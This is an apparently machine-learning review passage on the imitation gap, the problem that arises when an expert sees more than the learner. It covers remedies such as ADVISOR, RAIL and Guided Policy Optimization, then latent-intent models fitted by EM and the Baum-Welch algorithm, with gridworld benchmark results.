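$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}(s)\,\big], \qquad w(s) = e^{-c\,D(s)}.$$

ADVISOR trains a second output of the network purely by imitation, so that it approximates the averaged policy. $D(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and this output. If the output reproduces the expert's choice, $D(s)$ is near zero and the weight on imitation is near one. The constant $c$ sets how fast the weight falls as $D(s)$ grows. Weihs and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 4 to 32 for Poisoned Doors.

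In the Lighthouse, before the learner has seen an end, the expert is certain which direction to take and the averaged policy gives each direction probability 1/2, so $D = \ln 2$. With $c = 4$, the weight on imitation is $2^{-4}$, or about 0.06, and the learner learns almost entirely from the reward. Once the learner has seen an end, it can predict the expert's direction, and the weight returns to one. At the first choice among four poisoned doors, $D = \ln 3$ and the weight is about 0.01.

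### What the gridworld tests found

To check that the size of the gap matters, Weihs and colleagues built a two-dimensional Lighthouse with the goal in a random corner of a square grid. They varied the learner's and the expert's sight radius over the odd numbers from 1 to 15, trained 25 learners by behavioural cloning for each pair of radii, and ran each learner for 200 episodes. The expert was always the best possible policy for its own radius. They encoded the observations so that even a linear model could represent any policy open to the learner, so a lack of network capacity cannot explain the results.

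Learners came close to the best possible episode length when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, but their performance dropped sharply when it saw even slightly further. A less capable expert was often better to copy. However, the widest gaps between how far the expert and learner could see did not consistently produce the worst learners. Weihs and colleagues attribute this to the training states changing as the learner improved, whereas the calculation above holds them fixed.

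Some of the failures were not caused by the difference in what the expert and learner could see. When both had a sight radius of 1 or both had a radius of 15, every cloning run came within 5% of the optimum, but when both had a radius of 5, only 52% did. ADVISOR came within 5% in every run, possibly because pursuing reward led it to explore more of the grid early on.

The other gridworld tests used Poisoned Doors and MiniGrid, a collection of small navigation tasks. In MiniGrid the learner had to cross a grid to the far corner, past rivers of lava that end the episode or walls that block the way. It saw a 7-by-7 patch of cells, while the expert computed shortest paths from the full map. In some versions the grid was dark until the learner used a light switch. The expert didn't need the light to find its route, so it never used the switch.

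Each method got 50 random hyperparameter settings, and the scores below estimate the best result from ten of them. The maximum score in MiniGrid is 1.

| Task | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | ADVISOR alone | Best ADVISOR variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Doors | −0.59 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lava, lit | 0.88 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Lava, dark, light stays on | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lava, dark, light lasts one step | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
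| Walls, lit | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Walls, dark, light stays on | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Walls, dark, light lasts one step | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The Poisoned Doors scores match the analysis. Imitation scored slightly above the predicted $-0.67$, possibly because the reported score is the best of ten settings. The reinforcement learning agent learned to avoid the unlocked doors but never found the code. ADVISOR scored the full 1, presumably because the expert could supply the digits once the learner had chosen the locked door. A variant that learned from fixed demonstrations, which never include the code, scored 0. Variants that began with pure imitation scored about $-0.1$.

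In the lit grids, imitation did well even though the expert could see the whole map. The goal is always in the same corner, and the learner's 7-by-7 view probably shows most gaps in time, so the expert's extra knowledge rarely changes the right move. ADVISOR alone did poorly there. Its best variant added demonstrations, but an ordinary combination of demonstrations and reinforcement learning scored exactly the same. These results suggest that an expert's privileged information harms imitation only when it often changes the expert's choices in ways the learner cannot predict.

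The training states also mattered. In lit lava, cloning scored 0.88 when it trained on states along the expert's path and 0.10 when it trained on states the learner itself had reached.

Weihs and colleagues also ran tests in realistic simulated buildings. When the learner received the direction and distance of its destination, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of episodes, imitation in 77% and reinforcement learning in 79%. In another task, the learner had to find a type of object somewhere in the building. A shortest-path expert walks directly to the object, so it never demonstrates how to search. Imitation succeeded in 14% of episodes on this task, ADVISOR in 30% and reinforcement learning alone in 32%.

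### Why separating the behaviours is not enough

A model that splits the Lighthouse demonstrations into "go left" and "go right" describes the expert correctly, but a new episode has no label showing which behaviour applies. Committing to one behaviour still stops the learner from repeatedly choosing a direction at random. In the Lighthouse, this solves most of the task, because walking in either direction reveals where the goal is. The learner then only needs to turn round if it reaches an empty end.

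In Poisoned Doors, committing to one of the separate behaviours ("open door 2", "open door 3" or "open door 4") gives an expected return of $-0.67$, the same as averaging all three. The best action is to enter the code, which none of these behaviours includes.

In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) placed an agent at the centre of a 9-by-9 gridworld called Corners. The goal was in one of the four corners, and only the expert could see which one. A policy cloned from the expert's recorded runs succeeded 24% of the time, although it had 60 steps in which to try the other corners. That is about what one would expect if the learner headed for one corner and got stuck there. When the learner also received the expert's observations, cloning succeeded every time.

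The behaviour that the learner misses is often a search for information. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses the standard puzzle TigerDoor as a test. Opening the correct one of two doors gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0. Listening reveals which door is correct but reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert can already see which door is correct, so it never listens. Its imitator therefore opens a door at random and gets an average reward of 0.5, whereas listening first would give 0.9.

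Li and colleagues also removed the listening action, so no search is possible, and raised the reward for a correct left door to 2. The imitator still chooses evenly between the doors and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door earns 1. The imitator does worse because the expert's actions show which door was correct but not how large the reward was.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You LEAP*, measured how much less models search images when answering questions after learning from an expert that sees more detail. The learner receives the whole photograph, while the expert, a frozen copy of the same model, receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part. Before training, the model used its zoom tool on every question. Four published models that had learned from such experts used it on 7% to 59% of questions. They also agreed with false statements about images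 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. The expert already has the close-up, so it answers confidently and never zooms, and the learner learns to do the same.

The same problem arises when a language model learns from a copy of itself that can see the reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, starting from failed attempts, the informed copy reached a correct answer in 77% of cases and the learner in 37%. By imitation, the learner can again at best match the copy's average behaviour over the possible solutions, which can leave it less certain than before.

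### Rewarding the search, or changing the expert

One remedy is to reward the learner for finding the information itself. Dai and colleagues score each zoom by how well the chosen region overlaps the crop that the expert received. Their smaller model kept using the tool on 87% of questions, and its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 5.5 points higher than that of a model trained by imitation alone. This approach depends on the missing information being in the learner's own image, where one zoom can recover it.

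ADVISOR needs only the task's ordinary reward, but it imitates the expert very little when most of the expert's choices are unpredictable. Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, with an expert trained on complete and exact measurements. It worked well when the learner had the same measurements. When they removed the joint velocities from the learner's measurements and added noise, ADVISOR performed no better than plain reinforcement learning.

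Their alternative, Guided Policy Optimization, trains the expert and the learner together so that the expert never gets far ahead. Each round has four steps:

1. The expert, which sees everything, acts in the environment and collects data.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the expert's policy.
3. The learner imitates the improved expert.
4. The expert's policy is reset to the learner's.

The modified TigerDoor shows why this works. Suppose both policies currently open the left door with probability $x$. In episodes where left is correct, the reward of 2 raises the expert's probability to $x + p$. Where right is correct, the smaller reward lowers it to $x - q$, with $q < p$. The learner cannot tell the episodes apart, so it copies the average, $x + (p-q)/2$, and moves towards the better door. Repeating the round eventually brings it to "always left". The learner is still averaging, but over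 small improvements to a policy it can carry out. Li and colleagues prove that, with exact steps, the learner's policy changes just as it would if reinforcement learning were applied to it directly.

In practice, the method replaces the full reset with a limit on how far the expert may move from the learner. It found the best policy in both TigerDoor puzzles, even when the learner trained by imitation alone. It also generally outperformed the alternatives on 28 simulated robot-control tasks with missing velocities and varying noise. It usually did best on 15 memory tasks, but it did worse than plain reinforcement learning on a hard counting task, where the learner's memory could not hold what it needed and a loose limit let the expert adopt behaviour the learner could not imitate.

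Mammadov and colleagues remove information that only the expert can see from the expert's input. Their method, RAIL, trains two encoders, one for the expert's observations and one for the learner's, to produce matching codes for the same moment and different codes for different moments. Information available to only one side does not help the codes match, so it tends to drop out of them. Reinforcement learning then trains a single policy on the expert's codes, and the learner runs that policy on its own codes.

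| Task | Cloning | DAgger | RAIL | Reinforcement learning on the learner's observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

In TunnelVision, the learner must turn to see obstacles that the expert sees without turning. In CollectHealth, the learner uses camera images to search a three-dimensional room for boxes, and the score is the share of boxes collected. RAIL closes the gap in both gridworlds, but so does reinforcement learning without any expert. RAIL's advantage over reinforcement learning appears with camera images, where learning directly from the learner's observations is harder.

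In Corners, Mammadov and colleagues checked that the expert's codes no longer contained the private fact by training a small network to predict the goal corner from them. It was right 25.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing, while another network predicted the agent's position perfectly. The separation depends on not letting the reward shape the encoders. When the reward did shape them, the expert still succeeded every time, but the learner's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

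Both methods use reward to train the expert. If the expert is a planning program, its designer can instead limit the information it receives. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, compares a planner that is given the object's location with one that has to search room by room.

### Putting a price on exploration

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, replace the reward signal with fixed demonstrations, a simulator of the possible hidden contexts, and a prior over the cost of exploration. Their test case is another tiger puzzle, with rewards of $10$ for finding gold, $-100$ for meeting the tiger and $-1$ for listening. Without discounting, and with perfectly reliable listening, an imitator that picks a door at random averages $-45$, while an agent that listens first earns $9$.

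The method first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, given the context of each one. The expert never listened, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward for listening. The designer therefore marks the states where exploration is allowed and assigns them a reward of $k$ times the maximum, with a prior over $k$. Finally, the method computes the policy that maximises expected reward given the inferred rewards and the learner's uncertainty about the context.

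The result depends on the prior. As the average $k$ approaches 1, listening becomes almost as attractive as the gold, so the agent listens for longer and finds the gold more often. When the average is exactly 1, it never opens a door. With a low $k$, it stops listening and gambles as the imitator does. In a larger gridworld maze, a middle range of $k$ values gave returns close to those from a hand-written reward. When the reward was inferred without the prior, the agent chose a door at random.

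Separating the contexts does help with the first step. In another test, the expert preferred one route but usually found it closed and took another. A model that left out the context learned a preference for the second route, while one that inferred the context for each demonstration recovered the correct preference.

Vuorio and colleagues made the problem easier in these experiments by giving the method the exact posterior over contexts and specifying in advance where exploration was possible. In a realistic task, both pieces of information could be as hard to obtain as a reward function.

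None of these remedies works from recordings alone. ADVISOR, Guided Policy Optimization and RAIL all need a reward and an environment to practise in. ADVISOR also needs an expert. The other two train their own, so they don't help when the only expert is a person whose behaviour has already been recorded. The Bayesian method can use such recordings, but it also needs a simulator and a designer's judgement of how heavily to penalise exploration.

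## How does a latent-state model separate the behaviours?

A latent-state model adds a variable that stands for whatever the recordings leave out, and gives each value of that variable its own policy. Fitting the model means searching for the policies, and the assignment of behaviour to policies, that together make the recorded actions most probable. The demonstrations don't need labels, but the recordings must show which actions belong to the same episode.

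The simplest such model gives each trajectory one latent state that never changes. This suits the corridor, where each expert keeps its type from entrance to exit.

### One type per trajectory

Suppose there are $K$ types. Type $z$ makes up a share $w_z$ of the episodes and acts by the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$. As Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, describe the process, nature draws a type at the start of each trajectory and that type generates all the rest. The probability of a recorded trajectory is then

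$$P(\tau) = C(\tau) \sum_{z} w_z \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z),$$

where $C(\tau)$ collects the start-state and transition probabilities, which do not affect the fit. Ordinary cloning in effect assumes a different expression:

$$P(\tau) = C(\tau) \prod_{t} \sum_{z} p(z \mid s_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z).$$

The mixture and cloning expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the product. In the mixture, the sum over types is outside the product over time steps, so each term follows one type through the whole episode. In the cloning expression, each step has its own sum, as if a new expert took over at each step. Shuffling the state-action pairs leaves the learner with only the cloning expression, because it removes the information about which pairs share a type.

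In the corridor, the mixture gives three left turns their true frequency of 36.5%, while the cloning expression gives 12.5%. The mixture also has a lower log loss after the first fork. The clone's loss is 0.69 at every fork, while the mixture's falls from 0.69 at the first fork to 0.47 at the second and 0.41 at the third, because each turn is evidence about the next.

If the type also affects the dynamics, as a van's load does, the transition probabilities move inside the sum and also provide evidence about the type. Kausik and colleagues rely mainly on this evidence. Their method groups trajectories by how the environment responded to the same action in the same state, and does not assume that the types act differently.

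### Fitting the types by expectation-maximisation

If the learner knew each trajectory's type, it could clone each type separately. It could also use Bayes' rule to estimate the types if it already had each type's policy. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess at the policies, then alternates between estimating the types and refitting the policies.

The expectation step, or E-step, computes the posterior probability that trajectory $i$ came from type $z$:

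$$r_i(z) = \frac{w_z \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)}{\sum_{z'} w_{z'} \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z')}.$$

The maximisation step, or M-step, sets each weight $w_z$ to the mean of $r_i(z)$ over the trajectories. It also refits the policy for each type $z$ by behavioural cloning, with trajectory $i$ weighted by $r_i(z)$.

Each round leaves the likelihood at least as high as before. To see why, write $f_z$ for the product of action probabilities under type $z$. For any weights $r_z$ that sum to one,

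$$\ln \sum_z w_z f_z \;\geq\; \sum_z r_z \ln \frac{w_z f_z}{r_z},$$

with equality when $r_z$ is the posterior. The E-step makes the two sides equal. The M-step then raises the right-hand side as far as it can, and the left-hand side has to rise at least as much.

Now take the corridor with unlimited data. Start with a poor guess, in which type A turns left with probability 0.6, type B with probability 0.4, and the weights are equal. For an episode with three left turns, the E-step gives

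$$r(A) = \frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.4^3} = \frac{0.216}{0.280} \approx 0.77.$$

For two left turns and one right turn, in any order, it gives $0.144 / 0.240 = 0.60$. The "limit" column below shows the values that the probabilities approach.

| Left turns | Share of episodes | $r(A)$, first round | $r(A)$, second round | $r(A)$, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.5% | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
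| 1 | 13.5% | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 36.5% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.001 |

The M-step then computes type A's new probability of turning left. It adds up the fraction of left turns in each kind of episode, weighted by how common the episode is and how much of it belongs to type A, and divides by type A's total share:

$$\frac{0.365 \times 0.771 \times 1 + 0.135 \times 0.60 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.135 \times 0.40 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.5} \approx 0.71.$$

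By symmetry, type B's probability falls to 0.29, and the weights stay equal. Further rounds raise type A's probability to 0.84, 0.89 and 0.899, approaching a limit of 0.9. The procedure recovers both policies from unlabelled episodes. The evidence is that all the turns in an episode agree more often than a single policy based on position can explain.

### Why the starting point matters

If both types start with the same policy, say 0.6, every trajectory is equally probable under both. The E-step therefore returns the starting weights, and the M-step gives both types the averaged policy, 0.5. Further rounds change nothing, and more data will not separate the types.

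A small difference between the two types' starting values is enough to break the tie. If they start just above and just below one half, each early round makes the difference about 2.3 times larger. Random starting values therefore work, but which type gets which name is also random. If type A started at 0.4 and type B at 0.6 instead, type A would end at 0.1.

In larger problems, a random start can also lead to a solution that no small step improves but is far from the best one. Kausik and colleagues tested this with a gridworld in which each trajectory came from one of two environments with different dynamics. EM from random starts assigned 73.2% of trajectories correctly on average, where guessing would give about half. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when they first estimated how much the transitions differed between each pair of trajectories, grouped the similar trajectories, and then ran EM.

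### Reading a new trajectory

The fitted model can classify an episode outside the training data. If an expert turns left, left and then right, the probability of that sequence is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ under type A and $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ under the other type. With equal weights, the posterior for type A is $0.081/0.090 = 90\%$. This is the same as after a single left turn, because the right turn cancels one of the left turns.

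In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used the same mixture for demonstrations with different goals, such as a driver going safely to the shops one day and rushing to a meeting the next. They describe each type by a reward function, which determines its policy, so their M-step is inverse reinforcement learning on weighted trajectories. This takes more computation than estimating a table of action probabilities and requires a model of the environment, but the reward function also gives a policy for states that the demonstrations never reached.

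It also gives a way to act for someone whose intent is uncertain. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the types' reward functions, weighted by the posterior, and find the best policy for that average. In the errands version of the corridor, each turn towards the person's own side earns a point. After left, left, right, another left turn is worth 0.9 points on average and a right turn 0.1, so this policy always turns left. An imitator that drew a type from the posterior and copied it would earn about 0.76 points per fork.

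### When the intent changes during the episode

One type per trajectory is wrong for a driver who decides halfway home to stop for petrol. Unhelkar and Shah (2019), in *Learning Models of Sequential Decision-Making with Partial Specification of Agent Behavior*, introduced a model for such cases, the Agent Markov Model. In the version that Seo and Unhelkar use, it has a finite set of intents $x$ and two components to learn:

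- the policy $\pi(a \mid s, x)$, the probability of each action given the state and the current intent;
- the intent dynamics $\zeta(x_t \mid s_t, x_{t-1})$, the probability of the next intent given the state and the last intent.

At the first step there is no last intent, so a placeholder takes its place and $\zeta$ gives the initial distribution. The joint probability of a trajectory and a sequence of intents is

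$$P(\tau, x_{0:T}) = C(\tau) \prod_{t=0}^{T} \zeta(x_t \mid s_t, x_{t-1})\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t, x_t).$$

The mixture of types is the special case in which the intent never changes after the first step. If $\zeta$ depends only on the state, and not on the previous intent, the actions at different steps are independent given the states, and the model reduces to the averaged policy.

The Agent Markov Model extends the hidden Markov model, a standard tool for speech and other sequences. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and it produces an observation at each step. In the Agent Markov Model, the intent is the unobserved state and the action is the observation. Both also depend on the environment's state, so arriving at a petrol station can change what the driver wants to do. The action also influences the environment's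 next state. Once the environment's states and the actions are recorded, the inference algorithms for hidden Markov models apply with little change.

### Inferring the sequence of intents

Unlike a type, a sequence of intents can take an enormous number of values. With four intents and 50 steps there are about $10^{30}$ sequences, far too many to list. The forward-backward algorithm avoids this by passing two sets of numbers along the trajectory. The forward numbers summarise the evidence up to each step:

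$$\alpha_t(x) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t, x) \sum_{x'} \zeta(x \mid s_t, x')\, \alpha_{t-1}(x').$$

The backward numbers, which equal 1 at the last step, summarise the evidence after it:

$$\beta_t(x) = \sum_{x'} \zeta(x' \mid s_{t+1}, x)\, \pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}, x')\, \beta_{t+1}(x').$$

The posterior for intent $x$ at step $t$ is proportional to $\alpha_t(x)\, \beta_t(x)$. With $K$ intents, each step takes about $K^2$ multiplications, so the 50-step example needs under a thousand in each direction. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, point out that the likelihood of a long sequence gets close to zero. Programs therefore rescale the numbers at every step or work with logarithms.

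We can illustrate the algorithm with corridor experts who change type with probability 0.2 before each of the second and third forks, again using the expert who turns left, left, then right.

| Fork | Turn | Probability of A, given the turns so far | Probability of A, given all three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | left | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | 0.28 | 0.28 |

When types were fixed, the expert was 90% likely to be type A throughout, so the final right turn looked like a slip. Now that the type can change, a change is the more likely explanation. The right turn also lowers the probability of type A at the second fork from 0.96 to 0.90, because the expert may have changed before that fork.

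Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, corrected a mistake of this kind in a 2016 algorithm, which did not use the information in later states about the latent state at a given step.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of intents. It replaces the sum in the forward recursion with a maximum and records which previous intent gave that maximum. After the last step, it picks the best final intent and traces the records backwards. In the example, this gives A, A, B, whose joint probability with the turns is 0.058, compared with 0.026 for A, A, A.

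Whether an untypical turn is more likely to be a slip or a change of type depends on how often experts change type. At a switching probability of 0.1, the two sequences would be equally likely, because a switch followed by a typical turn and no switch followed by an untypical turn both have probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

### Re-estimating the policy and the intent dynamics

The M-step again refits the model to weighted data. Write $\gamma_t(x)$ for the posterior probability of intent $x$ at step $t$, and $\xi_t(x', x)$ for the posterior probability that the intent went from $x'$ to $x$ between steps $t-1$ and $t$. For a small table of states, the updates are ratios of expected counts over all trajectories:

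$$\pi(a \mid s, x) = \frac{\sum_{t:\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a} \gamma_t(x)}{\sum_{t:\, s_t = s} \gamma_t(x)}, \qquad \zeta(x \mid s, x') = \frac{\sum_{t:\, s_t = s} \xi_t(x', x)}{\sum_{t:\, s_t = s} \sum_{y} \xi_t(x', y)}.$$

In the example, the turns left, left and right count as 0.62 of a switch from type A to type B before the third fork, and as 0.28 of a case where the type stayed A. Alternating these updates with the forward-backward pass is called the Baum-Welch algorithm, a form of expectation-maximization (EM).

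A neural network has no table of counts to fill in, so Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, take a gradient step on the weighted log loss instead. They interpret this as soft clustering, in which each recorded action belongs partly to several latent states and shifts each state's policy towards that action in proportion to how strongly it belongs to that state. Giammarino and Paschalidis developed a version that updates after every new state-action pair, whereas the usual algorithm must process the whole dataset in every round.

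One can also infer the intents with the Viterbi algorithm and then treat them as recorded data. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) and Seo and Unhelkar's IDIL algorithm both do this. Any imitation method that accepts a state that includes the intent can then learn from the completed trajectories. This includes occupancy-matching methods, which are less prone to compounding errors than cloning is.

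Assigning each episode wholly to its likelier type introduces some bias, because the assignment is sometimes wrong. In the original corridor with fixed types, this method gives left-turn probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09 after one round, and the estimates then stop changing. About 2.8% of each type's episodes turn mostly in the other type's usual direction and are put in the other group, which makes both types look more consistent than they are. The bias is small here because three turns usually reveal the type, but it would be larger if the behaviours overlapped more.

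### The same model under the name of options

Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning developed almost the same model so that an agent could plan with skills that last several steps, such as "go through the door". They call these skills options. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a probability of terminating in each state. A higher-level policy picks the next option whenever one terminates.

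When demonstrations contain only states and actions, the options are latent states, and finding them is the same inference problem. *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* calls this hierarchical behavioural cloning. In a grid of four rooms, Fox and colleagues' algorithm found two options that moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms and two that moved it from side to side. They also found that fixing the higher-level policy to pick every option equally often did not reduce the quality of the options much. The actions within a segment are usually enough to identify the option that produced them.

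Jing and colleagues rewrite the option model so that it makes one choice at every step. If $h(x \mid s)$ is the higher-level policy and $b_{x'}(s)$ the probability that option $x'$ terminates, then

$$\zeta(x \mid s, x') = b_{x'}(s)\, h(x \mid s) + \big(1 - b_{x'}(s)\big)\, \mathbf{1}(x = x').$$

This has the form of the intent dynamics, and *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) treats the Agent Markov Model as equivalent to a policy over such one-step options. The general $\zeta$ is more flexible, because in the formula above the old option affects whether a new option is chosen but not which one. Two drivers at the same junction would pick their next goals with the same probabilities, even if one had just refuelled and the other had just dropped off a passenger. The general model can give them different probabilities,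 but with four intents it has to learn 12 numbers per state, while the option model has to learn 7.

### Changes that depend on more than the last intent

Neither version tracks how long an intent has lasted, beyond what the state shows. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the intent dynamics with a small recurrent network that takes the history as input and outputs a probability for each intent. The paper tests this in a 5-by-5 gridworld where the expert heads for one corner but may switch to the opposite one. The chance of switching rises by 15 percentage points with each barrier the expert has met since its last switch, up to 90%, and the learner does not see the barrier count.

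The recurrent model predicted held-out actions best, but a model with Markov intent dynamics was nearly as accurate. The difference was clearer in the rewards they inferred for the expert who had given up, where the Markov model was less accurate. Part of the recurrent model's advantage in prediction may be an artefact, because its network reads the current action as well as the preceding state before it assigns an intention. To use the model as a policy, one would have to limit the actions its network reads to earlier ones.

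A latent state that combined the intention with the barrier count would also handle this gridworld. The count stops mattering after six barriers, so 14 latent states would be enough, but the designer would have to know in advance that barriers matter. Orlov-Savko and colleagues (2022) propose a related extension, the Factorial Agent Markov Model, in which several latent factors change over time and together determine the behaviour.

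### How to draw the latent state at run time

After training, the learner has a policy for each latent state but no expert whose latent state it could infer, so it has to choose a latent state itself. How it chooses determines whether the behaviours stay separate.

If each trajectory has one type, the learner draws it from the weights $w_z$ at the start and keeps it until the episode ends. If intents can change within a trajectory, the learner draws the first from the initial distribution and each later one from $\zeta(x_t \mid s_t, x_{t-1})$, so the intent carries over between steps and changes about as often as the experts' intents did. Options work the same way. *OneDemo* (2026) describes the standard procedure, call-and-return, in which the agent draws an option and follows its policy until the option terminates.

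It might seem just as good to redraw the latent state at every step from $p(z \mid s)$, its distribution among the recorded visits to the current state. But then the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_z p(z \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid s, z),$$

independently of everything the learner did before. This is the averaged policy again, however well the fitted model separates the types. Jing and colleagues criticise an earlier hierarchical method on similar grounds, because it lets the state alone determine the option and ignores the previous one.

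The corridor shows how much the three procedures differ:

| How the learner draws its type | Runs in which all three turns agree |
|---|---|
| Once, at the entrance | 73% |
| Changes with probability 0.2 before each later fork | 50% |
| Afresh at every fork, from position alone | 25% |

The correct figure depends on whether the experts change type. If they keep the same type, it is 73%, and the fitted dynamics will show no switching. If they change type with probability 0.2, it is 50%, and a learner that kept one type throughout would be more consistent than the experts.

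The learner can redraw its type during an episode without harm if it draws from the posterior given the whole episode so far, including its own turns. With fixed types, this gives the same policy as cloning with the earlier turns included in the state. Over many runs, the learner therefore produces the same mix of trajectories as one that draws its type once per run.

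## How well do latent-state models do on gridworld-style benchmarks?

The corridor is an easy case for a latent-state model, because the model has only three turns to explain and unlimited episodes to learn from. In a harder test, the expert changes its intent during the episode and there are too few demonstrations to cover every state. Seo and Unhelkar ran such tests in 2024 with IDIL, their method for fitting the Agent Markov Model. IDIL matched or nearly matched the expert on four of six navigation and box-moving tasks, while behavioural cloning failed on all six. But the latent states may not explain the difference on every task.

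### How IDIL trains

IDIL follows the pattern of expectation-maximisation, but it also practises in the environment. It repeats four steps:

1. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the likeliest sequence of intents for each demonstration, given the current policy and intent dynamics.
2. It runs the current model in the environment and records the states, the actions and the intents that the model chose.
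3. It updates the policy, treating the state and the current intent together as the state.
4. It updates the intent dynamics, treating the state and the previous intent together as the state, and the next intent as the action.

Steps 3 and 4 are then ordinary imitation problems, and IDIL solves both with IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state and derives a policy from those values. Like GAIL, IQ-Learn is designed to match the expert's occupancy and needs practice in the environment but no reward signal. It doesn't train the policy against a second network as GAIL does, which tends to make training more stable.

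It is enough to solve the two problems separately. Write $x^-$ for the previous intent and $\rho$ for occupancy, now counted over intents as well. Then

$$\pi(a \mid s, x) = \frac{\rho(s,a,x)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a',x)}, \qquad \zeta(x \mid s, x^-) = \frac{\rho(s,x,x^-)}{\sum_{x'} \rho(s,x',x^-)}.$$

A learner that matches the expert on both occupancies therefore has the expert's policy and intent dynamics. But the estimates of the expert's occupancies depend on the intents inferred in step 1, which are little better than guesses at first. Seo and Unhelkar prove that the loss never rises if the updates are small and their different estimates of the expert's occupancy roughly agree. Even then, training can stop at a local optimum with the wrong intents.

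### The tasks and the scores

In MultiGoals, an agent moves freely in a 5-by-5 arena with two to five landmarks and has to visit them all, in any order. It earns 10 points for each landmark it reaches for the first time and loses 0.1 per time step. The scripted expert picks any unvisited landmark, goes there, and picks again. The intent is the landmark the expert is heading for, and the recorded state is just the agent's position.

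OneMover is a 7-by-7 grid in which the agent carries three boxes to a truck. The state contains the positions of the agent and the boxes, which gives about 1,000 states. The expert has four possible intents, one for each box and one for the truck. In Movers, a person and a robot move boxes together, and Seo and Unhelkar treat the robot as part of the environment.

Training used 44 of the 66 human demonstrations for Movers and 50 of the 100 generated demonstrations for each of the other tasks. The baselines for IDIL were behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn on its own, and Option-GAIL, an adversarial method by Jing and colleagues that also has latent states. The last column below shows results for a version of IDIL that received the true intents for 20% of the training demonstrations.

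| Task | Expert | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Option-GAIL | IDIL | IDIL, 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGoals-2 | 15.2 | −8.7 | −2.6 | −10.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| MultiGoals-3 | 22.3 | −7.1 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| MultiGoals-4 | 29.1 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −13.3 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| MultiGoals-5 | 40.1 | −6.3 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −200 | −45.7 | −200 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
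| Movers | −67.6 | −200 | −65.6 | −200 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

The failing scores on MultiGoals are consistent with a limit of 200 steps per episode, which would subtract 20 points. If that is the limit, the clone reached on average about 1.3 of the three landmarks per episode on MultiGoals-3.

Small differences in this table mean little. Each score is an average over only three training runs, and the runs sometimes varied widely. IQ-Learn's 6.1 on MultiGoals-3 has a standard deviation of 14.8. Seo and Unhelkar also evaluated the learners every 20,000 steps, over eight episodes each time, and reported the best result. Training for up to six million steps can produce 300 such evaluations, so the best one is partly luck. That may be why IDIL appears to beat the expert on MultiGoals-2. Choosing the best result also requires the task reward, which an imitation learner isn't supposed to have.

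IDIL also received the set of possible intents in advance, and Seo and Unhelkar tuned its settings by grid search but took those for IQ-Learn and Option-GAIL from the original papers. These advantages are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between IDIL and the other methods on MultiGoals-5.

### Why cloning fails on OneMover

On OneMover, IQ-Learn scores as well as the expert even though, like cloning, it does not model the expert's intents, so averaging over those intents probably doesn't explain why cloning fails there.

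The occupancy theorem predicts IQ-Learn's success, because the recorded state lacks only the expert's intended box, and that choice affects neither the reward nor the dynamics. With enough data, a clone that sampled its actions would perform equally well.

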